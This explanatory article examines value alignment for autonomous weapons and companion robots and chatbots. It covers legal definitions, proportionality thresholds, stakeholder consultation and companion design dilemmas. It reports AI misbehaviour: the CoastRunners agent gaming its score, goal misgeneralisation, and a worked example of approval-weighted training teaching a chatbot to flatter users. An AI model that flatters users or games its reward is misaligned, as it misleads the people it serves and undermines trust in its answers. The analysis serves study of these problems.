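# Value alignment in autonomous weapons and in companion AI

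## What do value alignment, autonomous weapons and companion AI mean?

Value alignment is the attempt to make an AI system's goals and behaviour fit the values or intentions it ought to serve. Most writing on the subject deals with AI in general, but the problem is more definite when a system has one job. An autonomous weapon finds targets and attacks them. A companion robot or chatbot keeps a person company or helps care for them. Armies, care homes and private users already have such systems, and somebody had to decide what goals each one should have and whose wishes count.

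The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates a technical problem from a normative one. The technical problem is how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative problem is which values to encode, and who has the right to choose them. An engineer could solve the technical problem without solving the normative one, for example by building a weapon that reliably hits whatever a war criminal wants it to hit.

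### Autonomous weapons

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs autonomous weapons, defines them as weapon systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets to attack, and engaging means using force against them.

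The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also explains how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile". So the user does not choose the specific object or person the weapon will hit, probably will not know which it will be, and cannot say exactly when or where the strike will happen.

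Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off with no further human choice, but the American directive does not apply to mines. Both definitions cover the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says the American definition arguably also covers the Israeli Harpy, a drone that, from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters. The ICRC reports that militaries now typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them.

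The U.S. Department of Defense classes a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, because the weapon can attack without waiting for anyone. It calls such a weapon operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that steers itself onto the tank a soldier picked is therefore semi-autonomous, however advanced its seeker, while a drone that searches for any tank of that model to attack is autonomous.

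The human choice is easier to identify in a remotely piloted drone. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, sit in a ground station, fly the aircraft over a satellite link, watch its video, choose the target and fire. Some of the flying may be automatic, but autonomy in navigation does not make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the American military, combines satellite pictures, drone video and other data and marks possible targets for officers to check. It has no weapon of its own, and people decide how to act on its recommendations. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026) said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The same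 Bloomberg News report describes a revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the military builds such systems, the distinction between recommending targets and attacking them will need to be redefined.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are already hard to tell apart in some cases. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a human has selected those targets. The American firm Anduril makes a real drone, the Altius, that can run a whole mission by itself, but the firm's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision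 on each attack. That procedure makes the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon, and a different procedure could make it an autonomous one without any change to the hardware. Outsiders may not be able to tell which procedure an army followed. Analysts still disagree over whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked retreating fighters in Libya without an operator, as some inferred from a 2021 United Nations report, and its manufacturer disputes that account.

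No treaty settles the definition of autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Turkish broadcaster Anews (2026) reported that their conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended with a mandate for two more years of expert work. The American definition may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

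### Companions

A companion is a robot or chatbot sold or used for company, emotional support or everyday care. The best-known companion robot is Paro, which is modelled on a baby harp seal and has white artificial fur. The Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata developed it for therapy, and care homes use it mostly with people who have dementia. Sensors under the fur register touch, light and sound. Paro moves its head and flippers, blinks and cries like a seal pup, but it cannot talk. It adjusts to its owner in one simple way, by tending to repeat whatever it was doing when stroked and to avoid whatever it was doing when hit.

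Replika, made by the American company Luka, is a companion chatbot. The user names a character, chooses its face, and talks to it by text or voice as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. The replies are written by a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Developers train these models to decline some requests, which is called refusal. Training can also make a model tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

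People usually use Paro with a nurse or carer nearby. They use chatbots on their own phones, where often nobody else sees the replies. A chatbot can also give advice, which Paro cannot, so it can be wrong in many more ways.

### Objectives and proxies

Engineers usually give a machine an objective function, a quantity to maximise or minimise, rather than putting a value into it directly. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this quantity is a numerical reward, and the system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward over time. The strokes that Paro responds to are a very simple form of reward.

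A driver using a navigation app wants a good journey, which means roughly one that is quick, safe, cheap and not much of a nuisance to anyone else. The app cannot measure all of that, so its engineers have it minimise travel time as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the driver really wants. On most days the proxy works well enough. But when an accident blocks the main road, the app does what it was designed to do and sends several hundred cars down a lane past a primary school to save each of them ninety seconds.

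The app could also go wrong with a good objective. Suppose its engineers trained it only on days when the motorway was the fastest route. It may have learned to head for the motorway instead of learning to arrive early, and nobody would notice until a flood slowed the motorway to a crawl. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions. The change in conditions is a distribution shift. In both failures the app departs from its designers' intent, meaning what the people who specified and built it wanted it to do. The objective they wrote down didn't match that intent in the school lane example, and neither did the goal the app learned from its training in the flooded motorway example.

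Autonomous weapons and companion AI both use proxies. A weapon's target profile is a proxy, since a radar signature stands in for "enemy air-defence battery". A chatbot company that wants its users to feel better, but measures how they rate each reply, is also using a proxy. Gabriel warns that a proxy that is almost right can still be disastrous when a system optimises it as far as possible. In his example, an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles, scoring heavily, and never finished the race.

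### Six things a machine could align with

Fixing the proxy requires knowing what it should stand for. Gabriel lists six candidates, and a machine can satisfy any one of them and still fail badly by the standard of another.

| What the machine aligns with | A weapon | A companion |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions**: what the person tells it to do | Sent to destroy every radar of one type in an area, it destroys one that its own side captured that morning. | Told to agree with everything, it agrees that the user can stop taking his heart pills. |
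| **Expressed intentions**: what the person means | It spares the captured radar, and just as faithfully carries out a raid that the commander means as a reprisal on a village. | It works out that a user wants to hide her drinking from her sister, and helps her do it. |
| **Revealed preferences**: what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Trained on past approvals, it copies the habits of tired officers who waved through nearly every night strike. | A user opens the app at two every morning, so it offers him more to talk about at two in the morning. |
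| **Informed preferences**: what the person would want if rational and informed | It holds fire where better information would have changed the commander's mind, but no information changes the mind of a commander bent on revenge. | It lets the user go to bed, as he would wish on reflection, and helps him humiliate a colleague, which he has reflected on at length. |
| **Interests**: what is objectively best for the person | It fires early to protect its own side's soldiers, which is good for them and bad for the family next door. | It tells a woman with dementia that her dead husband is at work, which spares her grief and is a lie. |
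| **Values**: what it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines that | It follows its own army's moral code, which an ally in the same operation may not share. | It follows its maker's view of what one may say about sex or God, which the user may find wrong. |

Gabriel objects to each of the earlier candidates, so he does not settle on any of them. Technical researchers largely agree that machines should not take instructions literally, because people can get exactly what they asked for and regret it, as King Midas did. Following intentions is better, but a person can be misinformed or intend harm. A system that works faster than people can direct it, such as a weapon that intercepts missiles, also needs sound defaults for situations in which nobody has formed an intention yet.

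Revealed preferences have the advantage that a machine can observe behaviour, but many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the machine cannot tell from watching which one the person has. Observation also provides little information about rare situations such as emergencies, which is a serious gap for a weapon. People can also prefer things that hurt them, through ignorance, addiction or other causes. Gabriel adds a point from the economist Amartya Sen, that people who have had little come to want little. Companion makers ought to worry about this, because someone who has been alone for years may be quite content with a chatbot and ask for nothing more, and that contentment is not evidence of what would be good for them.

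Preferences can still be bad after we correct for ignorance and confused reasoning because, as David Hume held, a perfectly informed and efficient reasoner can have any goal. Interests are a better basis for alignment because people disagree less about health, safety, relationships and autonomy than about what is rational to want. But people are not entitled to everything that is in their interest; theft, for example, can benefit the thief. Gabriel therefore proposes aligning AI with values, meaning moral principles that let a person direct the AI within fixed limits. He does not claim to know the right principles, and thinks the task is to find a fair way for people who reasonably disagree to choose them.

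For most of this discussion, Gabriel considers one person and one machine. This suits a companion fairly well, because the person who gives the instructions is usually also the person who benefits or is harmed. An exception is when a care home buys Paro for a resident. The one-person case suits a weapon badly, because the instructions, intentions and preferences all belong to the commander. The people within range are considered only if their interests count alongside the commander's, or if the values include them.

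### Law, orders and purpose

States have already written down part of the answer to who else counts when weapons are used. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what a party to a war may attack, and how. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, and three of its rules are most relevant to them.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A warship is a military objective by nature, but a school becomes one only in certain circumstances, such as when troops fire from it. The ICRC argues that fixed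 target profiles work tolerably well for warships but very poorly for schools and people.

Under the rule of *proportionality*, even an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so somebody has to judge before the attack what would be excessive in the circumstances.

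The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. They must check that the target is what they think it is, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, warn them where circumstances allow, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

A military's own orders rank below the law. Rules of engagement set out when and how its forces may use force. They are often stricter than the law for policy reasons. For example, a government that fears escalation may forbid its ships to fire first, even where the law would let them. Commander's intent is a commander's statement of an operation's purpose and the result it should bring about, which lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan fails. A platoon might be ordered to guard a bridge, knowing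 that the purpose is to keep the enemy from crossing the river. If the bridge has collapsed by the time the platoon arrives, it guards a ford instead.

These correspond roughly to items on Gabriel's list. Rules of engagement are instructions, commander's intent is an expressed intention, and humanitarian law is a set of values that states have agreed on. The U.S. Department of Defense directive uses all three to define an "unintended engagement" as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This is close to a definition of misalignment for a weapon, though the directive does not use the word alignment. The directive also requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. This requirement is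 related to the demand for meaningful human control, by which campaigners and many governments mean that people should keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to be responsible for its attacks.

### An early comparison

In *Artificial intelligence, ethics and human values*, De Swarte, Boufous and Escalle (2019) used two extreme cases, combat drones that bring death and companion robots that support life, to ask whether AI could respect human values better than humans do. The paper is short and its proposals are exploratory.

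Its main proposal is utilitarian, and rests on the theory of software agents. The designer gives the machine a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. In the standard form of the idea, the machine then works out an expected utility for every action open to it,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the machine takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the value of that outcome. It takes the action with the highest total. For a drone the outcomes would include damage to the enemy and harm to civilians; for a companion robot, a patient's comfort and safety.

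A utility function alone would not keep a drone within the law. Suppose that destroying an enemy battery is worth 500 and each civilian death subtracts 100. The drone would attack if doing so would kill four civilians, but not if it would kill six. This resembles a judgement of proportionality, although the law supplies no such numbers. But the same function could violate the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians whatever the gain. If killing an officer's family would break his will to fight, and that were worth enough, the drone would kill them. Gabriel makes the general point that rights set limits no total of benefits can override, and that it may be hard to guarantee respect for them in a machine that learns and decides mainly by maximising a quantity.

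The 2019 paper bases the ethics of combat drones on military ethics and on human values in fighting. Any such ethics has to address who is responsible for a wrongful attack. Some writers think autonomy can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm because nobody controlled or foresaw it.

De Swarte, Boufous and Escalle hold that a companion robot can endanger a person's social, moral and physical integrity even though nobody programs it to hurt people or offend their dignity. Their ethical condition is that the robots should help nursing staff take better care of patients, not replace them. This condition applies more to the care home than to the machine. A manager who bought Paro robot seals and dismissed the night nurse would break it, even if the seals worked as designed.

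## Whose values are built into an autonomous weapon?

Many people put values into an autonomous weapon, and most of them never meet. Take a hypothetical drone that searches a district for rocket launchers mounted on lorries and attacks any it finds. Whether it fires on a lorry carrying pipes depends partly on earlier choices by diplomats, government lawyers, generals, a field commander, a contractor's engineers and whoever labelled the training pictures. An army that buys a real weapon of this kind faces the same choices.

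### From the treaty to the threshold

States wrote the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. A government can decline to join, as the United States has, though the United States accepts that customary law binds it to respect proportionality. The public has one limited source of influence, the Martens Clause, which says that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Austria has argued that the clause lets the law on autonomous weapons develop along with public concern. Russia holds that humanity and public conscience alone cannot justify restrictions.

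Each government then decides what the rules require of its own forces. Its lawyers have to say, for instance, whether a drone may attack a launcher parked beside a clinic without a person first weighing the danger to the patients. They may prefer to leave such questions open. In the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* (2025), a review of a book about machine learning, U.S. Army lawyer Benjamin Zeskind points out that the United States has avoided committing itself to fixed criteria and weights for these judgements because it wants to keep legal and operational "maneuver space". A government can give a human commander a vague standard, but software needs a definite one, so somebody further down the chain will supply it if the lawyers don't.

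Military headquarters turn law and policy into orders. In the U.S. military, a combatant command, such as the headquarters in charge of forces in the Middle East, usually decides how sure its forces must be of a target's identity. Zeskind compares applying this policy to a court weighing evidence. Military lawyers help a commander judge how far to trust an informant or an intercepted phone call, and the certainty they look for is based on experience, not an exact probability. The commander in the field also sets the goal. She may want every launcher destroyed on Monday but none touched on Tuesday, when ceasefire talks begin.

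Procurement officers give the contractor's engineers a specification, but it can't cover everything, so the engineers decide some matters that look purely technical. If they save weight by fitting a drone with only a heat camera, it may miss a red cross painted on a lorry's roof, and no rule of engagement can make it detect one. A supplier may also try to restrict how the military uses its product, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

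The training data also contain human judgements. Someone goes through thousands of pictures and marks each lorry as a launcher or as civilian. Many pictures will be unclear, and even a short instruction such as "if in doubt, mark it as a launcher" teaches the drone to make the same guess. The danger is greater when the weapon sorts people. The UN's disarmament research institute has warned that a weapon may use gender, age and race to tell fighters from civilians, and Ireland has told the UN that a weapon might class civilian men as combatants because men have traditionally done the fighting. Zeskind adds that units train and fight differently in different theatres of war. A system that imitates them may continue a practice from one theatre that soldiers in another have already dropped because it didn't work.

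Somebody also sets the threshold, the level of confidence at which the drone attacks. Suppose that the drone's confidence figures are accurate, and that its owners consider a wrongful attack *k* times as bad as letting a real launcher escape. If the probability that the lorry is a launcher is *p*, attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *k* and holding fire has an expected cost of *p*. Attacking costs less when (1 − *p*) × *k* < *p*, which works out as

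*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

Setting a 90% confidence threshold for attacking means treating a wrongful attack as nine times as bad as a missed launcher, and setting it at 99% means treating it as ninety-nine times as bad. An engineer who picks 90% because it did well in tests has made that value judgement, even if she hasn't thought about it.

The driver of the lorry, the families who live along the road and the crew of a real launcher have no part in this. Their government may have roughly represented them when states negotiated the treaties, but the side that owns the drone decides everything after that. Armies have always set their rules of engagement without asking the enemy's villagers to approve them, but autonomy moves the decision earlier. A driver who sees a soldier aiming at him can raise his hands, and the soldier can reconsider. The drone will probably respond to raised hands only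 if somebody thought about them months before and included them in the specification and the training images.

### A number the law does not supply

The threshold deals with doubt about the target. Weighing the harm to bystanders takes another number. Here is an illustrative rule, far cruder than a real army would want. The drone attacks if

*p* × *V* > *w* × *D*,

where *p* is the probability that the target is genuine, *V* is its military value, *D* is the number of civilian deaths to expect, and *w* is the weight given to each death. Suppose the probability is 0.9, the value is 10 and the expected deaths are 2. The left side comes to 9. With a weight of 3 the right side is 6, so the drone attacks. With a weight of 5 the right side is 10, so it holds fire. The lorry, the street and the evidence are the same in both cases.

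The decision flips at a weight of 4.5, and since the law of proportionality doesn't set the weight, someone must choose whether it is above or below 4.5. The American *Law of War Manual*, which Zeskind quotes, explains that states have kept even the word "proportionality" out of their treaties because it might wrongly suggest that a "precise comparison" is possible. Judges find the comparison hard even when they have years to make it. In 2013 a United Nations tribunal ruled that Bosnian Croat forces had done disproportionate harm to the Muslims of Mostar by destroying the city's Old Bridge, which the opposing army used for supplies. In 2017 the appeal judges overturned the convictions for destroying the bridge because they considered it a military target.

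The outcome also depends on the value assigned to the target. If a staff officer raises it from 10 to 12, the left side becomes 10.8 and the drone attacks even with a weight of 5. The rule also counts two certain deaths the same as a one-in-ten chance of twenty deaths, which a commander might not. More seriously, if the value is 20 and the probability only 0.5, a drone with a weight of 3 will attack (10 against 6), though the lorry is as likely as not to be a plumber's. The plumber's own death isn't in *D* unless someone remembered to include it. Lawyers would want a separate minimum for the probability, and choosing that minimum would be another value judgement.

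A developer could train the drone on officers' past decisions instead of writing down a weight, but the drone's choices would still imply one. Suppose that officers facing this target, with its 9 on the left side, regularly accepted two expected deaths and refused three. They were behaving as though the weight lay between 3 and 4.5, and a drone that copied them well would do the same. That weight would be hard to dispute because nobody would have stated it.

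### Can software carry a commander's intent?

Zeskind thinks coding the law is only half the problem, and the other half is coding the context. Two strikes can look identical from the air, yet one can be proportionate and the other excessive because of something no battlefield sensor would detect. Peace negotiations may have reached a delicate stage, or newspapers may be giving heavy coverage to a strike that killed civilians last week. Soldiers learn from their commander how such things affect their mission, through meetings, phone calls, emails and formal orders. The commander's intent can change every day, even in a low-intensity conflict, and a single sentence in a phone call can amount to an order.

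He asks how programmers could keep up with changes in intent. They would have to obtain the new intent, interpret it, quantify it, write the code, test it, collect comments from specialists and test it again before the weapon flew. If the fighting moved faster than that, the military would have to decide which steps to skip and what risk to accept. Commanders could make the weapon more predictable by confining it to a defined area, but at some point such restrictions would remove the reason for having it.

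Zeskind asks "whose values, judgment, and legal interpretation would be imbued into the algorithm" even if engineers could quantify proportionality and context. He complains that most academic debate about human control concerns where in the process a person should stand, and hardly ever which person. The people who correct a system during training differ in experience and ability, and those differences may determine how the weapon behaves.

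His argument is strongest for weapons that hunt for hours over a wide area where civilians live. It matters less for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because a captain wants much the same thing done about them every day. A change of intent also doesn't always need new code. A commander can set the area, the hours and the types of target before launch, or ground the drone on the day of the talks. A language model might read an amended order in plain English. But settings can express only what an engineer provided a setting for, and a language model's reading of "go easy near the market" would depend on how its maker trained it, whereas a lieutenant who isn't sure what the colonel meant can usually ask.

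### Asking people which values to build in

One remedy is to discuss the values before anyone builds the weapon. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that no technology of any scale is neutral, because it makes some outcomes more likely and others less. Designers therefore bear some responsibility for those outcomes. They need methods that involve the people a technology will affect while not building it is still an option. One such method is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1990s.

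Designers who use value sensitive design move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical work. In the conceptual work, they ask which values are at stake and whose they are. Friedman counts as stakeholders both the people who use a technology and those it affects without their using it, which for a weapon would include the people it is aimed at. In the empirical work, designers interview, survey or observe these people to find out what they care about and what they would give up for it. In the technical work, they examine how a design helps or harms those values, and change the design.

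A designer who writes "safety" in a weapon's specification has to say whose safety is meant. For example, some pistols have the safety catch built into the trigger, which prevents accidental shots without the delay of moving a separate lever. This design is safer for the soldier holding the gun but less safe for the person in front of it.

Abstract values must also become something an engineer can build. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a doctoral thesis that the Dutch army supported, uses a framework that turns values into norms, and norms into requirements that people can check from outside the system by observing its inputs and outputs. For example, "accountability" might become the norm that a commander can review every attack, and then the requirement that the drone save the images it acted on. A review after each mission informs the norms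 for the next one.

Verdiesen found little research on how soldiers or the public see responsibility for these weapons. In an early survey on the subject, *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2019) asked a sample of Dutch military personnel and a sample of civilians about nine things, including blame, trust, human dignity and anxiety. Both groups felt more anxious about autonomous weapons than about human-operated drones, and respondents thought the human-operated drones showed more respect for human dignity. The samples were small. The scenario described a car carrying weapons and a known insurgent, approaching fast from behind some mountains, and soldiers who had served abroad may have interpreted it differently from civilians who had never seen anything like it.

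For the next study, Verdiesen invited 33 experts to online panels. Fourteen took part, from the Dutch defence ministry, research, policy, industry and an NGO, and twelve gave usable answers. They read about an armed drone that protects soldiers while they clear a road of bombs. The drone detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers. The experts ranked five actions the drone might take next, discussed the values involved, and ranked the actions again.

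The experts most preferred that the drone only warn the soldiers. Their second choice was for it to ask permission to fire when it recognised weapons, and their third was for it to ask permission when it had also recognised the faces of three enemy fighters with 99% confidence. The two options in which the drone fired by itself came last both before and after the discussion. Only the order of these two changed, with the experts first preferring the automatic attack without face recognition and then the one with it. Most of them said they hadn't changed their order or hadn't meant to, and with twelve people the swap may mean nothing.

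The experts' discussion is more useful. A computer vision specialist considered 99% too uncertain to rely on, while the soldiers thought the same figure showed that the drone was reliable. So even people in one small meeting would have set different thresholds. Participants also noticed that the researchers' list of sixteen values left out distinction, necessity and precaution, which are a large part of the law of war.

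When asked about values, people tend to call all of them important, because they don't have to choose between them. In *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) used a method that makes people choose. A group that included engineers, lawyers, ethicists and NGO staff first met anonymously online. They settled on two machines, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs, and on features that would serve different values. The researchers then asked 1,980 Australians to improve both machines with a budget that covered at most about a quarter of the options. For the submarine, people could buy more human decision-making, better sonar, more parts made in Australia or allied countries, or more batteries. The drone's options included video of its bombings, limits on where it could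 fly and an emergency communication system.

When asked directly, 54% of participants supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, and 33% opposed them. Even the opponents chose different mixtures of features, some with more human control and some with less. Participants in general valued human control, but they cared as much or more about other things, such as whether the machine was reliable, whether anyone could verify what it had done and whether its owners could recover it. For the submarine, they most often pushed Australian self-sufficiency towards its maximum.

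This is better evidence than a yes-or-no poll about killer robots, but it only covers Australians. Both the Dutch and the Australian researchers consulted the side that would own the weapon. By the method's own standard, the villagers under the drone are stakeholders too, but nobody asked them. It is hard to see how an army could ask them before a war, when it may not know where the war will be. Some critics also say that value sensitive design has no ethical commitments of its own, so designers who follow it may give the majority what it wants while severely harming a minority.

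Secrecy makes consultation harder still. Weapon designs are classified, and a firm competing for a contract doesn't want rivals to see its plans. Designers can talk to outsiders about a hypothetical drone, as the Dutch and Australian researchers did, but the method depends on going back to people with each new version of the real one. The published work on weapons has mostly stopped before the technical stage, so there is little evidence yet that the method changes the weapons that get built. A defence ministry could run the whole process in secret with people who have security clearance, but then outsiders would have to trust its account of the result.

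Agreement on values wouldn't guarantee agreement on designs either. Two teams of engineers can both promise accountability, but one builds a drone that sends its commander every picture before it fires, while the other builds a drone that keeps a log for investigators to read afterwards. Even Australia, Britain and the United States, close allies with similar norms, differ in how they train soldiers to think about force and in what the law requires them to test. An army that buys its drones abroad also gets the maker's interpretation of accountability. Shared technical standards would narrow these differences, but states have not agreed on any.

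### Where governments agree on the human role

Governments have the same trouble with "human control". In 2024, at the General Assembly's request, the UN Secretary-General collected states' views on autonomous weapons. Of the 45 states that responded, 40 stressed the need to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Forty also wanted new rules or other measures, and about two-thirds wanted a binding treaty. Eleven called for outright bans, 29 preferred to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and three opposed any new prohibition.

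The figure of 40 makes the agreement look firmer than it is. China wants artificial intelligence to be "always under human control", which could mean many different things. France would prohibit weapons that operate without human control and a responsible chain of command, but would allow what it calls partially autonomous ones. Kiribati considers a weapon unlawful unless its users can predict and understand how it will function and can limit its effects. The drone that hunts for launchers might be acceptable to France, since a commander sends it out and answers for it. It might still fail Kiribati's test, because she can't predict which lorry it will hit. States do not seem to have agreed on what human involvement must consist of, since Canada asked them to do so.

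A few governments with advanced armed forces doubt that human control is the right requirement. The United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" and thinks a focus on control may obscure the real difficulties. Israel calls human control "not an end in and of itself". South Korea says the law doesn't necessarily require human involvement, and Australia finds no express requirement for it in humanitarian law. These states judge an attack by whether it complies with the law, and they see a human operator as one possible means of compliance. Fiji and Guatemala object to delegating the killing to machines at all. Fiji says that letting machines take human life reduces people to data points. A more accurate drone would not meet that objection. The Geneva negotiations have to accommodate both positions.

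States disagree less about responsibility. Britain does not want a treaty to slow military technology needlessly, but it told the Secretary-General that accountability cannot pass to a machine. Canada said that humans are responsible for the use of force.

Only 15 of the 45 states, including Fiji and New Zealand, mentioned bias in data or algorithms, though a mistake in either could lead a weapon to treat every young man in a district as a fighter. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a campaign group, warned in its submission that richer countries may test and use these weapons in poorer ones. The people who labelled the training pictures might then never have seen the kind of lorry that a farmer there drives to market.

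## Whose values are built into a companion, and what pulls it away from them?

A driver has no say in the settings of an autonomous weapon that patrols the road, but the user of a companion has far more influence over it, because she talks to it every day and can usually switch it off. Others also want something from the companion. Her family may want to know that she is safe, and her care home may want quieter nights. The provider, the company that makes or runs the companion, wants to earn money and avoid scandals. The state wants the provider to obey the law, and may have views on what a machine should tell a child.

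These wishes are usually compatible. A robot that cheers up a resident pleases her, her son, the night nurse and the firm that made it. The choice of values matters when one of them wants the companion to do something that another would forbid.

### A fall that the resident wants to hide

Imagine that Margaret, 84, lives in a care home. Her daughter has bought her a small robot that chats, plays the radio, and alerts the daughter and the night staff if it detects a fall. At 3 a.m. one night, Margaret slips beside her bed. She gets up, feels fine, and asks the robot not to tell anyone, because she thinks the home will move her to the nursing floor.

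Margaret is an adult, the room is her home, and she has given a clear instruction. Her daughter bought the robot for this situation, and would point out that an old person who hits her head can feel well for hours before becoming dangerously ill. The care home needs to know about falls to prevent the next one, though a manager who worries about inspections might not mind if some went unrecorded. The provider could face a lawsuit if the robot keeps quiet and Margaret dies. The state may require the home to record falls, and may also protect Margaret's medical information from her daughter.

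If the robot obeys Margaret by not reporting her falls, it fails at the job her daughter paid for. But a robot that reports every fall may protect her less than it seems to. Suppose she will fall ten times this year, and one fall, equally likely to be any of the ten, will be serious. If the reports annoy her so much that she shuts the robot in the wardrobe after the third fall, it has a 70% chance of missing the serious one. If the robot instead reports only when it detects signs of injury, and recognises a serious fall four times out of five, that chance drops to 20%, provided that the less frequent reports persuade her to leave it out of the wardrobe.

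It would be better to settle this before anyone falls. When the robot arrives, the staff could ask Margaret which falls it should report and to whom. She might accept a message to the nurse but not to her daughter. If she then falls at three in the morning, the robot could remind her what she agreed to. It shouldn't promise to keep the fall secret and then report it, because she would be right never to trust it again. An agreement is less useful if Margaret has dementia and can't remember it or judge the danger. Someone else must then decide how much her privacy counts. The obvious person is her daughter, who is also the customer, and a company that sells robots to families has a commercial reason to put the family's worries ahead of Margaret's privacy.

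The user of a chatbot on a phone is normally also the customer, so the main conflict is between the user and the provider. Often, what the user wants in the moment also conflicts with what would be good for them.

### What the user wants and what the provider earns

A widower used to go to a bowls club on Thursdays, but now he prefers each week to stay at home and talk to a chatbot. By spring he may have lost touch with the club and regret it. A good friend would sometimes tell him to go out, even if it meant losing his company for the evening. A provider that built the same advice into its chatbot would be encouraging its customer to use the product less.

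He may also be right to stay at home, perhaps because he never liked bowls. An adult is entitled to choose his own company, and a provider that overrides him for his own good replaces his values with its own. His choice on any one evening is an unreliable guide to what the chatbot should do, but the provider's opinion of his interests may be no better.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and that providers gain from longer use in each case. The incentive probably isn't equally strong in all three. Advertisers pay for attention, so every extra minute can bring in money. Under a flat monthly subscription, every extra message raises the provider's computing costs, and the provider mainly needs the user to renew. But a user attached to a chatbot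 is more likely to renew, so the provider gains from the attachment whether or not it is good for the user.

### How training on approval produces flattery

A provider can end up with a flattering chatbot without intending to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT, its general-purpose assistant. Engineers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's responses to each prompt with a set of reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

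Suppose a man tells the model that his sister has stopped speaking to him because he hasn't repaid a loan, and asks whether she is overreacting. A candid response would tell him to pay her back. A flattering one would tell him that he's under a lot of pressure and deserves more patience. Assume that assessors score the candid response 0.8 for quality and the flattering one 0.5, but that only 50% of users would give the candid response a thumbs-up, compared with 90% for the flattering one. If approval has a weight of *w* in the total reward and quality has the rest, the two responses earn

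candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

With a weight of 0.3, the candid response wins by 0.71 to 0.62, and training makes candour more likely. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering response wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The result flips at 3/7, or about 0.43. Engineers who raise the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 because they want to listen to their users will teach the model to flatter them, though nobody chose flattery as a goal. If this happens across thousands of prompts about loans, novels and business plans, the model learns to agree with the user, because that is what the winning responses have in common.

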